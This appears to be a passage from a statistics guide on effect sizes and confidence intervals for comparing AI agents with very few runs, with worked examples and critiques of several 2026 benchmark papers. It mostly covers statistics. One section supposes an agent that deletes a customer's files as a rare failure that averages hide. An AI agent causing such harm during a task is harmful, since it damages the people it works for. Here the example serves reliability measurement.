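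In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI agents that search software for security flaws. The test used three deliberately vulnerable programs with 108 known flaws, and each agent made three runs. The paper recommends reporting both a t-test and Cohen's d, and warns that with so few runs, a non-significant result is not evidence of no difference.

In one comparison, an agent called PentAGI scored 12 percentage points higher than one called Strix on a combined measure of flaws found and false alarms. The p-value was 0.058, just above the significance threshold, but Cohen's d was 2.17. Dismissing the 12-point gap because of the p-value would have been a mistake, but the large d doesn't establish that PentAGI is better either. Hedges' correction would reduce d to about 1.7, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval for the gap from about −1 to 25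 points. The t-test result also depends heavily on the assumption of normality, since the p-value from an exact two-sided rank test with three runs per agent can't be below 0.10.

Conde and colleagues don't always follow their own warning. They describe PentAGI and a third agent, Claude Code, as "genuinely the most similar in behavior" because they found no significant difference between them and considered the values of d moderate at most. But d was 0.85, 1.25 and 1.55 on three of the four measures, and they count anything above 0.8 as large. Their data don't settle whether the two agents are similar.

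Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *ClawForge*. They tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks and deliberately reported no intervals or significance tests, because they were building a benchmark and not comparing nearly tied models. They advise readers to focus on large gaps, such as the spread in success rates from 17% to 90% on resuming interrupted work, and to give little weight to small differences in rank.

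That is sensible advice, but readers need an error bar to know which differences are small. The top two models solved 45.3% and 42.3% of the tasks. Miller's formula gives the leader an interval of about five points either way, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the tasks come from only 17 scenarios. With 362 tasks, Lai and colleagues could have reported this interval with almost no extra work.

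*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how fast their code runs, acknowledges that one of its competitions has only ten problems, so the significance tests there have little power. It calls a model a "tied leader" if no other model significantly beats it. In a large competition, this is a cautious way to avoid declaring false winners. With ten problems, a model can share the lead just because the test is too weak to show that it is worse, so the estimated gaps between models matter more than the list of leaders.

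*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a more suitable rule for very small evaluations. When only a few rearrangements are possible, it sets a minimum effect size in advance and uses the test only as supporting evidence. If A's developers had set the minimum at δ = 0.60, the result of 0.48 would fall short, whatever the p-value. With a minimum of 0.40, the result would pass, but a p-value of 0.25 would offer hardly any support.

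## How uncertain is a Cliff's delta computed from five scores per system?

With five scores per system, chance alone can easily produce a δ as large as the 0.48 between A and B. A 95% confidence interval around that value covers more than half of the scale from −1 to +1.

### How often equal systems look different

Suppose two systems are identical, and each earns five independent scores with no ties. The first system wins between 0 and 25 of the pairs, so δ has 26 possible values from −1 to +1, in steps of 0.08. None of them is exactly 0. If we count the 252 equally likely ways to split ten scores between the systems, the labels from the 2006 cut-offs come up this often:

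| δ (either sign) | Label | Splits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 or 0.12 | negligible | 78 | 31% |
| 0.20 or 0.28 | small | 68 | 27% |
| 0.36 or 0.44 | medium | 50 | 20% |
| 0.52 to 1.00 | large | 56 | 22% |

Identical systems therefore get a label of at least "small" 69% of the time and at least "medium" 42% of the time. The lower cut-offs credited to Vargha and Delaney, which avoid the mistake in the 2006 conversion, raise these rates to 84% and 55%, and 31% of results are "large".

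The problem grows with the number of comparisons. Five systems make ten pairs, and if all five are equally good, about two of the ten comparisons will look "large" on average. Authors tend to highlight the biggest difference they find. In ten comparisons of identical systems, each with fresh scores, the biggest δ is at least 0.68 in either direction 63% of the time.

The usual corrections for multiple comparisons work on p-values, and with five scores per system the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, which requires complete separation. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, 0.008 becomes 0.08, so no result can be significant. Complete separation remains significant with at most six comparisons, the number of pairs among four systems. Under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Doria and colleagues used, one complete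 separation among ten comparisons is not significant by itself, but two are.

In a 2019 review of statistical practice in software engineering, Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton list multiple testing among the practices that statisticians disagree about. Whatever their position, authors can help readers by stating how many comparisons they made and how many "large" values they would expect by chance.

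### What more scores would change

For two identical systems with no ties, the variance of δ is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n_A + n_B + 1}{3\,n_A n_B}$$

With five scores per system and no real difference between the systems, the variance of Cliff's delta is 11/75 = 0.147, so its standard deviation is 0.38. A typical chance result is therefore about as big as a "medium" effect.

| Scores per system | Standard deviation of δ | "Small" or more | "Medium" or more | "Large" |
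|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 69% | 42% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 58% | 22% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

With 20 scores per system, a "large" δ is unlikely to come from chance alone, but a "small" δ is weak evidence even with 30. These rates assume independent scores, so five runs on each of four tasks do not count as 20 scores.

### Shared tasks have different odds

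The rates above do not apply when both systems attempt the same tasks, as A and B did. Ignoring ties, two equally good systems are equally likely to win any given task, so the number of wins for one system follows the same odds as the number of heads in five coin tosses. The within-task delta is ±1 in 2 of the 32 possible patterns of wins, ±0.6 in 10, and ±0.2 in the other 20. By the 2006 cut-offs, the delta is "large" in 12 of the 32 patterns, so equally good systems show a "large" difference 37.5% of the time.

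Sharing tasks usually has the opposite effect on the standard δ. If the tasks differ enough in difficulty, the comparisons between different tasks cancel out and δ must lie between −0.20 and 0.20, so identical systems would never show a "large" effect.

The right p-value for a particular data set comes from swapping the two systems' scores within each task in all 32 possible ways and recalculating δ each time. For A and B, this gives p = 0.0625, the same as the matched test on their leads.

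### A standard error for δ

A confidence interval needs an estimate of how much δ would vary if the evaluators collected new scores. Cliff derived one from the dominance matrix. With $n$ scores per system, the variance of δ is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{(n-1)\left(\sigma_{\text{row}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{col}}^2\right) + \sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}{n^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{row}}^2$ measures how much A's possible scores differ in how well they do against B's, and $\sigma_{\text{col}}^2$ measures the same for B's scores against A's. The last term, $\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2$, is the variance of the individual +1, 0 and −1 entries.

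The formula for identical systems is a special case. A random score is then equally likely to fall at any percentile of the other system's distribution, so its average result against that system is spread evenly between −1 and +1, which gives a variance of 1/3. The individual entries are +1 or −1 equally often, so their variance is 1. Substituting these values gives (2n + 1)/(3n²), which is again 11/75 for five scores.

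For real data, Feng and Cliff give an unbiased estimate of the variance. With equal numbers of scores, it is

$$s^2 = \frac{n^2\left(\sum(\text{row mean}-\delta)^2 + \sum(\text{column mean}-\delta)^2\right) - \sum(\text{cell}-\delta)^2}{n^2(n-1)^2}$$

For A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The row means are −0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0. Their squared differences from 0.48 add up to 1.728.
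2. The column means are 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Their squared differences add up to 0.768.
3. The squared differences of the 25 cells add up to 18.24.
4. The variance is (25 × 2.496 − 18.24)/(25 × 16) = 0.1104, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.33.

Kitchenham and Madeyski use a slightly different estimate, which comes out larger here and gives a standard error of 0.36.

Both versions treat A's and B's scores as independent groups. When the same tasks are hard for both systems, much of the variation from the choice of tasks moves both systems' scores in the same direction. The standard error then tends to overstate how much δ would change with a new set of shared tasks.

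### An interval that stays on the scale

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.17 to 1.13. The upper limit is impossible, since δ cannot exceed 1.

This happens because the method assumes that δ varies equally wherever its true value lies. In fact it varies less near the ends of the scale. If A almost always wins, there are few losses that could turn up or disappear in a new sample. Feng and Cliff use an asymmetric interval that allows for this. Write $\hat\delta$ for the sample value and δ for the unknown true value. Their formula is equivalent to assuming that the variance is proportional to 1 − δ², and keeping every value of δ that satisfies

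$$(\hat\delta - \delta)^2 \le z^2 s^2\,\frac{1-\delta^2}{1-\hat\delta^2}$$

where $z$ is the multiplier, such as 1.96. Solving for the two limits gives

$$\delta = \frac{\hat\delta - \hat\delta^3 \pm z s\sqrt{(1-\hat\delta^2)^2 + z^2 s^2}}{1-\hat\delta^2 + z^2 s^2}$$

For A and B, this is (0.369 ± 0.657)/1.194, so the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.86. The true δ could modestly favour B, or it could be high enough that A wins almost every comparison.

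The multiplier 1.96 suits large samples. Feng and Cliff's formula instead uses a multiplier from the t-distribution, but they don't state the degrees of freedom, which determine how far the multiplier exceeds 1.96. With eight degrees of freedom, the usual choice for two groups of five, the multiplier is 2.31 and the interval widens to −0.34 to 0.89.

This matters a lot with five scores. For identical systems, a 95% interval should leave out 0 no more than 5% of the time. Calculating each interval for all 252 splits shows how often it actually does so:

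| Interval | A and B | Leaves out 0 for identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, multiplier 1.96 | −0.17 to 1.13 | 12% |
| Asymmetric, multiplier 1.96 | −0.24 to 0.86 | 8% |
| Asymmetric, multiplier 2.31 | −0.34 to 0.89 | 4% |

For groups this small, the last version is the best of the three. (The two asymmetric rows use a special rule for complete separation, described below.)

### Simulations with ten or more scores

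Feng and Cliff tested the asymmetric interval on simulated data from four families of distributions, some strongly skewed. They used groups of 10 and 30 scores and drew 2,000 pairs of samples for each condition. For comparison, they ran Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

When the true δ was 0, the asymmetric interval excluded 0 at most about 5% of the time, and only 2.1% of the time with ten normally distributed scores per group and equal variances. The symmetric interval excluded 0 more than 6% of the time when at least one group had ten scores.

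The asymmetric interval contained the true δ about 95% of the time or more, unless δ was above roughly 0.7. With ten normal scores per group, coverage was 96.4% for a δ of 0.36 but 92.1% for a δ of 0.82. The interval's lowest coverage was 86.2%, with ten scores from the more variable group and 30 from the other. Welch's interval for the difference in means did better in that case but was less reliable with skewed scores, where its coverage fell as low as 85.1%.

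The asymmetric interval has a little less power than Welch's test. When the true δ was 0.52 and each group had ten normally distributed scores, the interval excluded 0 in 46% of samples, compared with 55% for Welch's test. With 30 scores per group, both figures were above 95%.

Feng and Cliff did not test groups of five, so their results may not hold for groups that small. The 8% in the table above comes from their formula with the large-sample multiplier.

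Kitchenham and Madeyski (2024), in *Recommendations for analysing and meta-analysing small sample size software engineering experiments*, compared δ and A12 with the standardised mean difference, which is Cohen's d. They found that the two non-parametric measures had negligible bias in small samples. Their supplement includes simulated experiments with two blocks and five scores per treatment in each block, so ten scores per treatment. Here are the results when the true d was 0.80, ignoring signs:

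| Distribution of scores | Average d | True δ | Average δ | Power, test on means | Power, test on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 51% | 44% |
| Gamma (moderately skewed) | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 52% | 45% |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 54% | 54% |
| Log-normal (strongly skewed) | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 70% | 84% |

Hedges' correction would lower each average d by about 5%. That removes the bias for normal scores but leaves an average d of about 1.03 for log-normal scores, where the true value is 0.80. A small sample from a strongly skewed distribution often misses the rare high scores, so its standard deviation is too small.

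The choice between the tests is less clear, because δ has more power for some distributions and less for others. Five scores are too few to tell which distribution applies. Kitchenham and Madeyski recommend parametric methods only for researchers who already know how their data are distributed.

They also found that tests based on A12 had at least as much power as tests based on δ. The two measures contain the same information, so the difference comes from how the intervals are built. Their interval for A12 is symmetric and uses a t multiplier that depends on the data. For A and B it runs from 0.32 to 1.16, which converts to a δ of −0.36 to 1 after capping the upper limit at δ's maximum. The lower limit is close to the −0.34 from the asymmetric formula.

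Anyone who uses the R package *reproducer* should check the order of the inputs, because `PHat.test(x, y)` and `Cliffd.test(y, x)` make the same comparison. The package reverses the order deliberately, to match older functions that researchers already use.

### Five experiments with the same true effect

The supplement also has data showing how unstable δ is with five scores per group. Kitchenham and Madeyski simulated five experiments with normally distributed scores and the same true effect, a d of 0.8, which is equivalent to a δ of about 0.43. The observed values of δ were 0.84, 0.20, −0.04, 0.44 and 0.76. By the 2006 cut-offs, two of these effects are large, one is medium, one is small, and one is negligible and in the wrong direction.

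Their simple average is 0.44, almost exactly right, and its asymmetric interval runs from 0.09 to 0.69. So 25 scores per group, collected in five separate experiments, showed the direction of the effect but not much about its size.

Researchers who combine studies often give more weight to estimates with smaller variances. With Cliff's delta and tiny groups, this can badly distort the combined estimate. The estimated variance was 0.04 for the experiment with a δ of 0.84 and 0.21 for the one with a δ of −0.04. The first estimate was no more reliable, since all five experiments had the same design and the same true effect. Its estimated variance was small only because δ happened to fall near the end of the scale. Weighting all five estimates by the inverse of their estimated variances would give a combined δ of about 0.64, roughly 1.5 times the true value.

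### When one system wins every comparison

The variance formula fails if every score of A exceeds every score of B. All 25 cells are then +1, so the rows, columns and cells do not vary and the estimated variance is zero. The interval would run from 1 to 1, wrongly implying that five scores per system are enough to be certain that A always wins.

Feng and Cliff replace the estimate with the largest variance that δ could have. This occurs when one system's scores are all either very high or very low, and the other system's scores all lie in between. An agent that either solves a task brilliantly or crashes would look like this next to a steady but mediocre one. Each of its scores beats all of the other system's scores or none of them, so 25 comparisons contain only five independent results. The variance is then (1 − δ²)/n, and the lower limit after complete separation is

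$$\delta_{\text{low}} = \frac{n - 1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With five scores per system, the lower limit is (5 − 3.84)/(5 + 3.84) = 0.13, so the interval runs from 0.13 to 1. This equals the Wilson interval for five passes out of five, 0.57 to 1, converted from A12 to δ. The lower limit is −0.12 with three scores per system, 0.02 with four, and 0.44 with ten.

This rule is cautious, but it creates an odd jump in the lower limit. If A loses one of the 25 pairs, δ falls to 0.92 and the ordinary asymmetric formula applies again. With a multiplier of 1.96, the formula gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.99, so a slightly worse result for A raises the lower limit from 0.13 to 0.60.

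Kitchenham and Madeyski describe the same problem in real data. In a pilot study, seven teams evaluated software designs both in person and in online meetings. Three teams started in person and four started online. The analysis compared how much each team's score changed between its two sessions. Every change in one group was higher than every change in the other, so δ was 1. The program they used switches to a method based on the binomial distribution in this case, and its interval ran from −0.05 to 1, so the result was not significant. They then changed one team's result so that it tied with a team in the other group. That lowered δ to 0.92, but the result became significant, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.99.

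(They give the standard error for the second case as 0.0168. By their own formula, that is the variance. The standard error is about 0.13, which is also the value that reproduces their interval.)

They fix this by giving the perfect result the variance of the nearly perfect one. Its δ stays at 1, with an interval from 0.31 to 1. This removes the contradiction and provides a usable variance for averaging several blocks or experiments, which was their main purpose. In their simulations with ten scores per treatment, tests on δ gave false positives less than 5% of the time.

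For very small groups, however, the remedy resolves the contradiction the wrong way. Seven teams can be split into groups of three and four in only 35 ways, so an exact rank-sum test gives p = 2/35 = 0.057 for the perfect result and 3/35 = 0.086 for the nearly perfect one. Neither is significant, so the narrow interval was the misleading one.

With five scores per system, the remedy would give an interval from 0.60 to 1 after complete separation. But if scores are normal with equal spread and the true δ is 0.60, complete separation happens about 11% of the time, so the data don't rule out 0.60. Under the same assumptions, the lower limit is about 0.31 if the interval excludes only values that would make complete separation less than 2.5% likely, as the Clopper–Pearson interval does for pass rates. Feng and Cliff's 0.13 is lower because it allows for much more unusual distributions. With so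 little data, 0.13 is the safer figure to report.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

A bootstrap seems to avoid these formulas, because it only resamples the observed scores. Ruscio and Gera recommend the *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bootstrap for A12. It adjusts which percentiles of the resampled values become the interval's limits, so the interval can be asymmetric. Their examples had between 83 and 4,519 people and used 1,999 resamples.

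Resampling treats the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores a system could earn, and five scores are a poor stand-in. They can form only 126 different resamples (ignoring order), none of which contains a new score. If an agent sometimes crashes but did not crash on these five tasks, no resample will include a crash, even if we draw a million resamples instead of 1,999.

When the scores are completely separated, with every score from A above every score from B, the same is true in every bootstrap resample, so every resampled δ is 1 and the interval has zero width. The BCa adjustment cannot fix this because it takes its limits from the same resampled values. If A loses one of the 25 pairs, δ is 1 in the 55% of resamples that omit A's lowest score or B's highest. The middle 95% of the resampled values then runs from 0.52 to 1. That lower limit is too high, because for normal scores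 even complete separation would justify a lower limit of only about 0.31.

The within-task delta has the same problem for A and B. A won all five tasks, so it wins every task in any resample, and the bootstrap interval is 1 to 1. An exact interval for the share of tasks that A wins works better. For five wins out of five, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.48 to 1. Doubling these limits and subtracting 1 gives −0.04 to 1 for the within-task delta, assuming that ties are impossible. This interval barely includes 0, so the data are just compatible with two equally good systems.

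## What does Cliff's delta miss, and which other measures show it?

Cliff's delta depends only on which score in each pair is higher. This makes it robust to arbitrary scales and outliers, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are or how much each system's scores vary. With three or more systems, it may not produce a ranking.

### Distance after complete separation

When every score from one system is higher than every score from the other, δ is at its limit, however far apart the scores are. If one system scores 6 on every task and the other scores 5, δ is the same as if they scored 10 and 0.

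*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested how disagreeable personalities affect teams of AI agents. Teams of three agents worked on five programming tasks, with either ordinary prompts or prompts that told each agent to be very unkind, uncooperative and selfish. A language model labelled the parts of their messages as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements. The table shows the share of labels that were not acknowledgements, so a high value means agents rarely accepted each other's ideas.

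| Model | Ordinary teams | Disagreeable teams | Cohen's d | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.93 | −12.39 | −1.00 |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 | 0.93 | −6.92 | −1.00 |

(The effect sizes are negative because they compare ordinary teams with disagreeable ones. The paper also uses the symbol δ for an unrelated ratio.)

The δ of −1.00 means every disagreeable team had a higher share than every ordinary team. It would still be −1.00 if the disagreeable teams had averaged 0.60, as long as the two sets of shares did not overlap.

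Cohen's d does measure distance, but it is almost twice as large for GPT-4o as for Grok-3, even though the prompt raised the share by 0.49 for both models. GPT-4o's standard deviations were only 0.042 and 0.037, which gives a pooled value of 0.0396 and a d of 0.49/0.0396, or about 12.4. Grok-3's d implies a pooled standard deviation of about 0.07. The d values differ because GPT-4o's teams behaved more consistently.

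Values this large also have little practical meaning. If the shares were normally distributed, even a d of 6.92 would mean that an ordinary team had the higher share in only about one pair in two million, a rate too low to check with a few runs on five tasks. The bootstrap intervals are also wide, from −18.51 to −10.38 for GPT-4o and from −12.74 to −5.36 for Grok-3.

The result also depends on the counting method. A message part can have several labels, and Keluskar and colleagues tried counting each part only once. With this method, the share rose from 0.51 to 0.69 for GPT-4o and from 0.48 to 0.63 for Grok-3, and the disagreeable teams varied more, so d would almost certainly be much smaller.

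Neither effect size shows whether the teams' work got worse. GPT-4o's teams completed 10.9 milestones on average with ordinary prompts and 9.5 with disagreeable ones (δ = 0.29), but the difference was not significant. The average for Grok-3's teams fell from 14.4 to 10.9 (δ = 0.76). The paper calls the milestone effects small or moderate, but a δ of 0.76 is large by all the usual cut-offs.

The change in communication is best described in the original units, where acknowledgements fell from 56% of labels to 7%. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* does the same for changes in agents' answers to a personality questionnaire. It gives the raw difference first and explains that a total of 0.92 across five traits is about 0.18 points per trait.

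δ becomes less sensitive to distance well before it reaches 1. For normal scores with equal spread, it is 0.52 when d is 1, 0.84 when d is 2, 0.97 when d is 3 and 0.995 when d is 4. The last increase is smaller than 0.08, the step between possible values of δ with five untied scores per system.

Ignoring the size of a gap is sometimes an advantage. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate programs that search for better code with simple ones that ask a language model for many solutions and keep the best. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate program, reached 2.63598 and a simple one reached 2.63590. A gap of that size matters near the best known result but hardly anywhere else, so averaging such gaps across problems would be misleading. The paper therefore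 counted the problems on which each method did at least as well as the other.

### Spread and rare failures

Suppose a steady system scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and an erratic one scores 0, 0, 5, 10, 10. Each of the steady system's scores is higher than two of the erratic system's scores, lower than two and equal to one, so δ is 0. Cohen's d is also 0 because the means are equal. Any measure of which system tends to score higher can miss a difference in spread like this.

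If a score of 0 means that the agent deleted a customer's files, two excellent results elsewhere do not make up for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research should therefore limit the probability and severity of the worst outcomes instead of reporting averages. Rare disasters hardly affect δ. If one system causes a disaster in 1% of runs and outscores the other system in all the rest, its δ is still 0.98.

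A mean reflects the size of a failure only if the scale records it. On a 0-to-10 scale, an agent that deletes the customer's files may get the same 0 as one that does nothing.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a within-task delta alongside three measures of reliability: the lowest score, the average of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs above a threshold. The average of the worst runs is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a term from finance. Here is how the two systems compare:

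| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Share scoring at least 5 | 100% | 60% |
| Share scoring at least 6 | 0% | 40% |

A different system does better in each of the last two rows, so evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the scores. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about approving AI agents for use in companies, similarly requires evaluators using CVaR to fix the definition of a loss, the share of worst runs and the acceptable risk in advance.

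With five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so CVaR is the lowest score. A low score proves that a bad failure can happen, but five runs without one prove little, because a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) suggests using limited resources to sample particular steps of an agent's work instead of complete runs, concentrating on steps whose results vary a lot and strongly affect how bad the worst runs are.

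Robust statistics can make this problem worse. Żatuchin adds a version of Cohen's d that trims the top and bottom 20% of scores. Trimming is reasonable for counts of recommended brands, where a few extreme values can dominate the result, but with five scores it removes the best and the worst, including one of the erratic system's two failures. Żatuchin also reports the spread, using the *quartile coefficient of dispersion*, which is the difference between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. It is 0 for the steady system and (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = 1 for the erratic one.

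### Probability of improvement

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, faced the problem of few runs earlier. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, noted that most studies made only three to ten runs per task. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time. One measure they recommended was the average *probability of improvement*, the chance that one algorithm outperforms another on a randomly chosen task:

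$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(A_m > B_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of tasks, and $A_m$ and $B_m$ are random scores on task $m$. If ties count as half, the probability of improvement is the average of the per-task A12 values. In the earlier example with five runs per task, the per-task δ values averaged 0.84, so it is (0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.92.

Agarwal and colleagues used the probability of improvement to check published claims of progress on Procgen, a benchmark with 16 tasks. Several of the claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely, and one algorithm had a 40% to 50% chance of beating the one it was claimed to beat. They acknowledged that the measure cannot distinguish an algorithm that is 1% better on every task from one that is 100% better, so they recommended using it alongside other measures, such as the average of the middle half of all runs and a *performance profile*,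 a graph of the share of runs above each possible score.

In 2026, Gideoni and colleagues applied it to agent scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of language model calls for answering a question. They compared scaffolds designed by ShinkaEvolve with the best of 50 that a language model had simply generated, on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The simple method seemed to be ahead after three evaluations, but after ten, the probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would do better was 0.49, or about even.

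Their printed formula compares the two methods' scores in order, first with first, second with second, and so on. That makes sense if each position is a task, and it would give 1.00 for A and B. If the scores come from repeated runs in no particular order, the pairing is arbitrary, and comparing every run with every other uses the data better.

To show why they prefer this measure to a mean, they imagine a scaffold that always gets 20% of questions right and another that gets 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The first wins 90% of comparisons, so its δ is 0.80, but the second has the higher mean, 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.8%. They treat the mean as misleading here, but it is the right measure for someone who wants the most correct answers over hundreds of runs, who should prefer the second scaffold. The first is the better choice for someone who needs a single run.

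### Three systems without a ranking

Suppose systems X, Y and Z have three scores each, which gives 9 score pairs for any two systems. X outscores Y in 5 of their 9 pairs, Y outscores Z in 5, and Z outscores X in 5. Cliff's δ for each comparison is (5 − 4)/9 ≈ 0.11.

| System | Scores | Mean | δ | Chance of the highest score of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 0.11 against Y | 37% |
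| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 0.11 against Z | 37% |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 0.11 against X | 26% |

No ranking fits all three comparisons, because each system beats one rival and loses to the other. Mathematicians call such comparisons *non-transitive*, and dice with these numbers on their faces are a well-known example. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) used the ratio of wins to losses and found the same kind of loop in real survival times from a randomized trial with 25,371 participants.

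Large effects cannot form such a loop, because in a loop of three systems at least one of the three δ values must be 0.24 or lower.

The within-task delta can also rank systems in a loop. If X scores 3, 1 and 2 on three shared tasks, Y scores 2, 3 and 1, and Z scores 1, 2 and 3, then X beats Y on two tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The standard δ is still 0 for every pair because all three systems have the same set of scores.

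A language model that judges answers two at a time may form a loop even on a single task, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such inconsistent preferences in groups of three models, both when the models were similar in strength and when they were far apart. Scoring each answer separately on a fixed scale prevents this kind of loop, but not loops between whole sets of scores.

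One remedy is to compare each system with a pool of all the scores. *Success-Odds* (2020) does this with three dice, each of which beats the next with a probability of 0.57, and all three tie against the pool. X, Y and Z also tie. Each system should have equal weight in the pool, because *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (2016) warns that if larger groups count for more, the results can change considerably with the number of scores per group. Adding or removing a system can still change the order.

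Gideoni and colleagues propose the *probability of dominance*, the chance that a run of one system beats a run of every other system at once. The last column of the table shows it for X, Y and Z. This measure also avoids loops, but it tends to reward erratic systems. Z comes last, although all three systems have the same mean and Z has the highest minimum score. The measure is therefore better suited to finding the best scaffold than to choosing an agent that must not fail.

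Performance profiles can show when a ranking is safe. If one system's profile is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first system *stochastically dominates* the second. This relation cannot form a loop. A dominates B because A's lowest score is above B's lowest, its second-lowest is above B's second-lowest, and so on. The profiles of X, Y and Z cross. Agarwal and colleagues note that profiles often cross in benchmarks with many tasks.

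### Other measures for A and B

We can compare δ with the other common measures by changing one score in the data for A and B. The first row below uses the original data, where A scored 9 on task 5.

| A's score on task 5 | Difference in means | Hodges–Lehmann shift | δ | Matched rank-biserial correlation | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 90 | 18.2 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
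| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The *difference in means* treats equal steps in score as equally valuable. It is the best choice when totals matter, such as cost, time saved or the number of tests passed. It also always ranks systems consistently, because each system has a single mean. However, one outlier can dominate it, as the second row shows.

The *Hodges–Lehmann shift* is the median of all 25 differences between one of A's scores and one of B's. These differences run from −5 to 8, and their median is 2. If A's scores have the same distribution as B's but are higher by a fixed amount, the shift estimates that amount. Otherwise, it is a typical difference between randomly chosen scores of A and B.

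Like the mean difference, it is measured in points and requires the steps between points to be equal, but changing the 9 to 90 leaves it at 2. It is therefore useful to report alongside δ when the units are meaningful but a few values may be extremely high, as with running times. It can also hide rare but very bad results, and it can produce loops in which X leads Y by 1 point, Y leads Z by 1, and Z leads X by 1.

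When ties are counted in the total, the *rank-biserial correlation* is another name for δ, with the same assumptions and limitations. The name is useful mainly for comparisons with studies that use it. Metsämuuronen gives a formula for it that uses B's Mann-Whitney U instead of A's, which here gives 1 − 2 × 6.5/25 = 0.48. Some authors always put the smaller U into this formula, which makes the result positive no matter which system did better.

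The matched version ranks A's leads on the tasks by size, ignoring their signs. It then subtracts the sum of the ranks for B's wins from the sum for A's wins and divides by the sum of all the ranks. A won every task, so the result is +1.00, the same as the within-task delta. If A crashes on task 5, its leads are 1, 2, 2, 3 and −7, with ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. The result is then (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33, which is lower than the within-task delta of 0.60 because the loss is larger than any of the wins and so gets the highest rank.

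The matched correlation is therefore better than the within-task delta when a big loss should count for more than a narrow one. However, unlike the within-task delta, it requires leads on different tasks to be comparable.

*Hedges' g* is useful for combining results from studies that use different scales, provided that each study has enough scores to estimate the standard deviation and the scores are not too skewed. Five scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Like Cohen's d, g can fall when A gets one unusually high score, as in the second row, and can be very large when each system's scores vary little.

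### Do non-parametric effect sizes have no drawbacks?

Meissel and Yao say that non-parametric effect sizes have "no drawbacks", even for normally distributed scores, except that they have traditionally been harder to calculate. This is nearly right for normal scores. The system with the higher mean is always more likely to win a comparison, even if the two systems' scores vary by different amounts, so δ cannot create a loop such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the spreads are equal, each value of d also corresponds to exactly one δ. The remaining drawbacks are a small loss of power and difficulty telling very large effects apart.

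The claim is weaker for the kind of scores that lead researchers to use δ. The loop between X, Y and Z and the disagreement over the two scaffolds are possible only because those scores are not normally distributed. In such cases, δ and the mean measure different things, so a researcher who needs the average result or the total cost loses that information by switching to δ.

Meissel and Yao also see a major advantage in δ measuring an effect across the entire distributions and not only at their centres. δ does use every score, but it reduces them to a balance of wins and losses, which is 0 when the steady system is compared with the erratic one.

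Metsämuuronen cites a 2014 article by Peng and Chen, who point out that δ and A12 are also hard to include in a meta-analysis if the original study reported neither and did not publish its data. A reader can calculate Cohen's d from the means, standard deviations and sample sizes that most studies report, but calculating δ from these requires assuming a distribution, which researchers hoped to avoid by using δ.

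## What can five tasks show about tasks that were not tested?

A outscored B on all five tasks. People can read that result as showing that A beats B on these five tasks, or that A beats B on tasks of this kind, including ones nobody has tried. More runs on the same five tasks can settle the first claim, but settling the second takes more tasks.

### Tested tasks and the tasks they stand for

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. On each task they tried 432 combinations of settings, including the time limit and the amount of guidance, with five runs per combination. Among serious attempts, 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same combination. Five runs were still enough, on average, to tell the combinations apart on these four tasks,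 but Wiedmann and colleagues say that more tasks would be needed to show how far specific rankings generalise.

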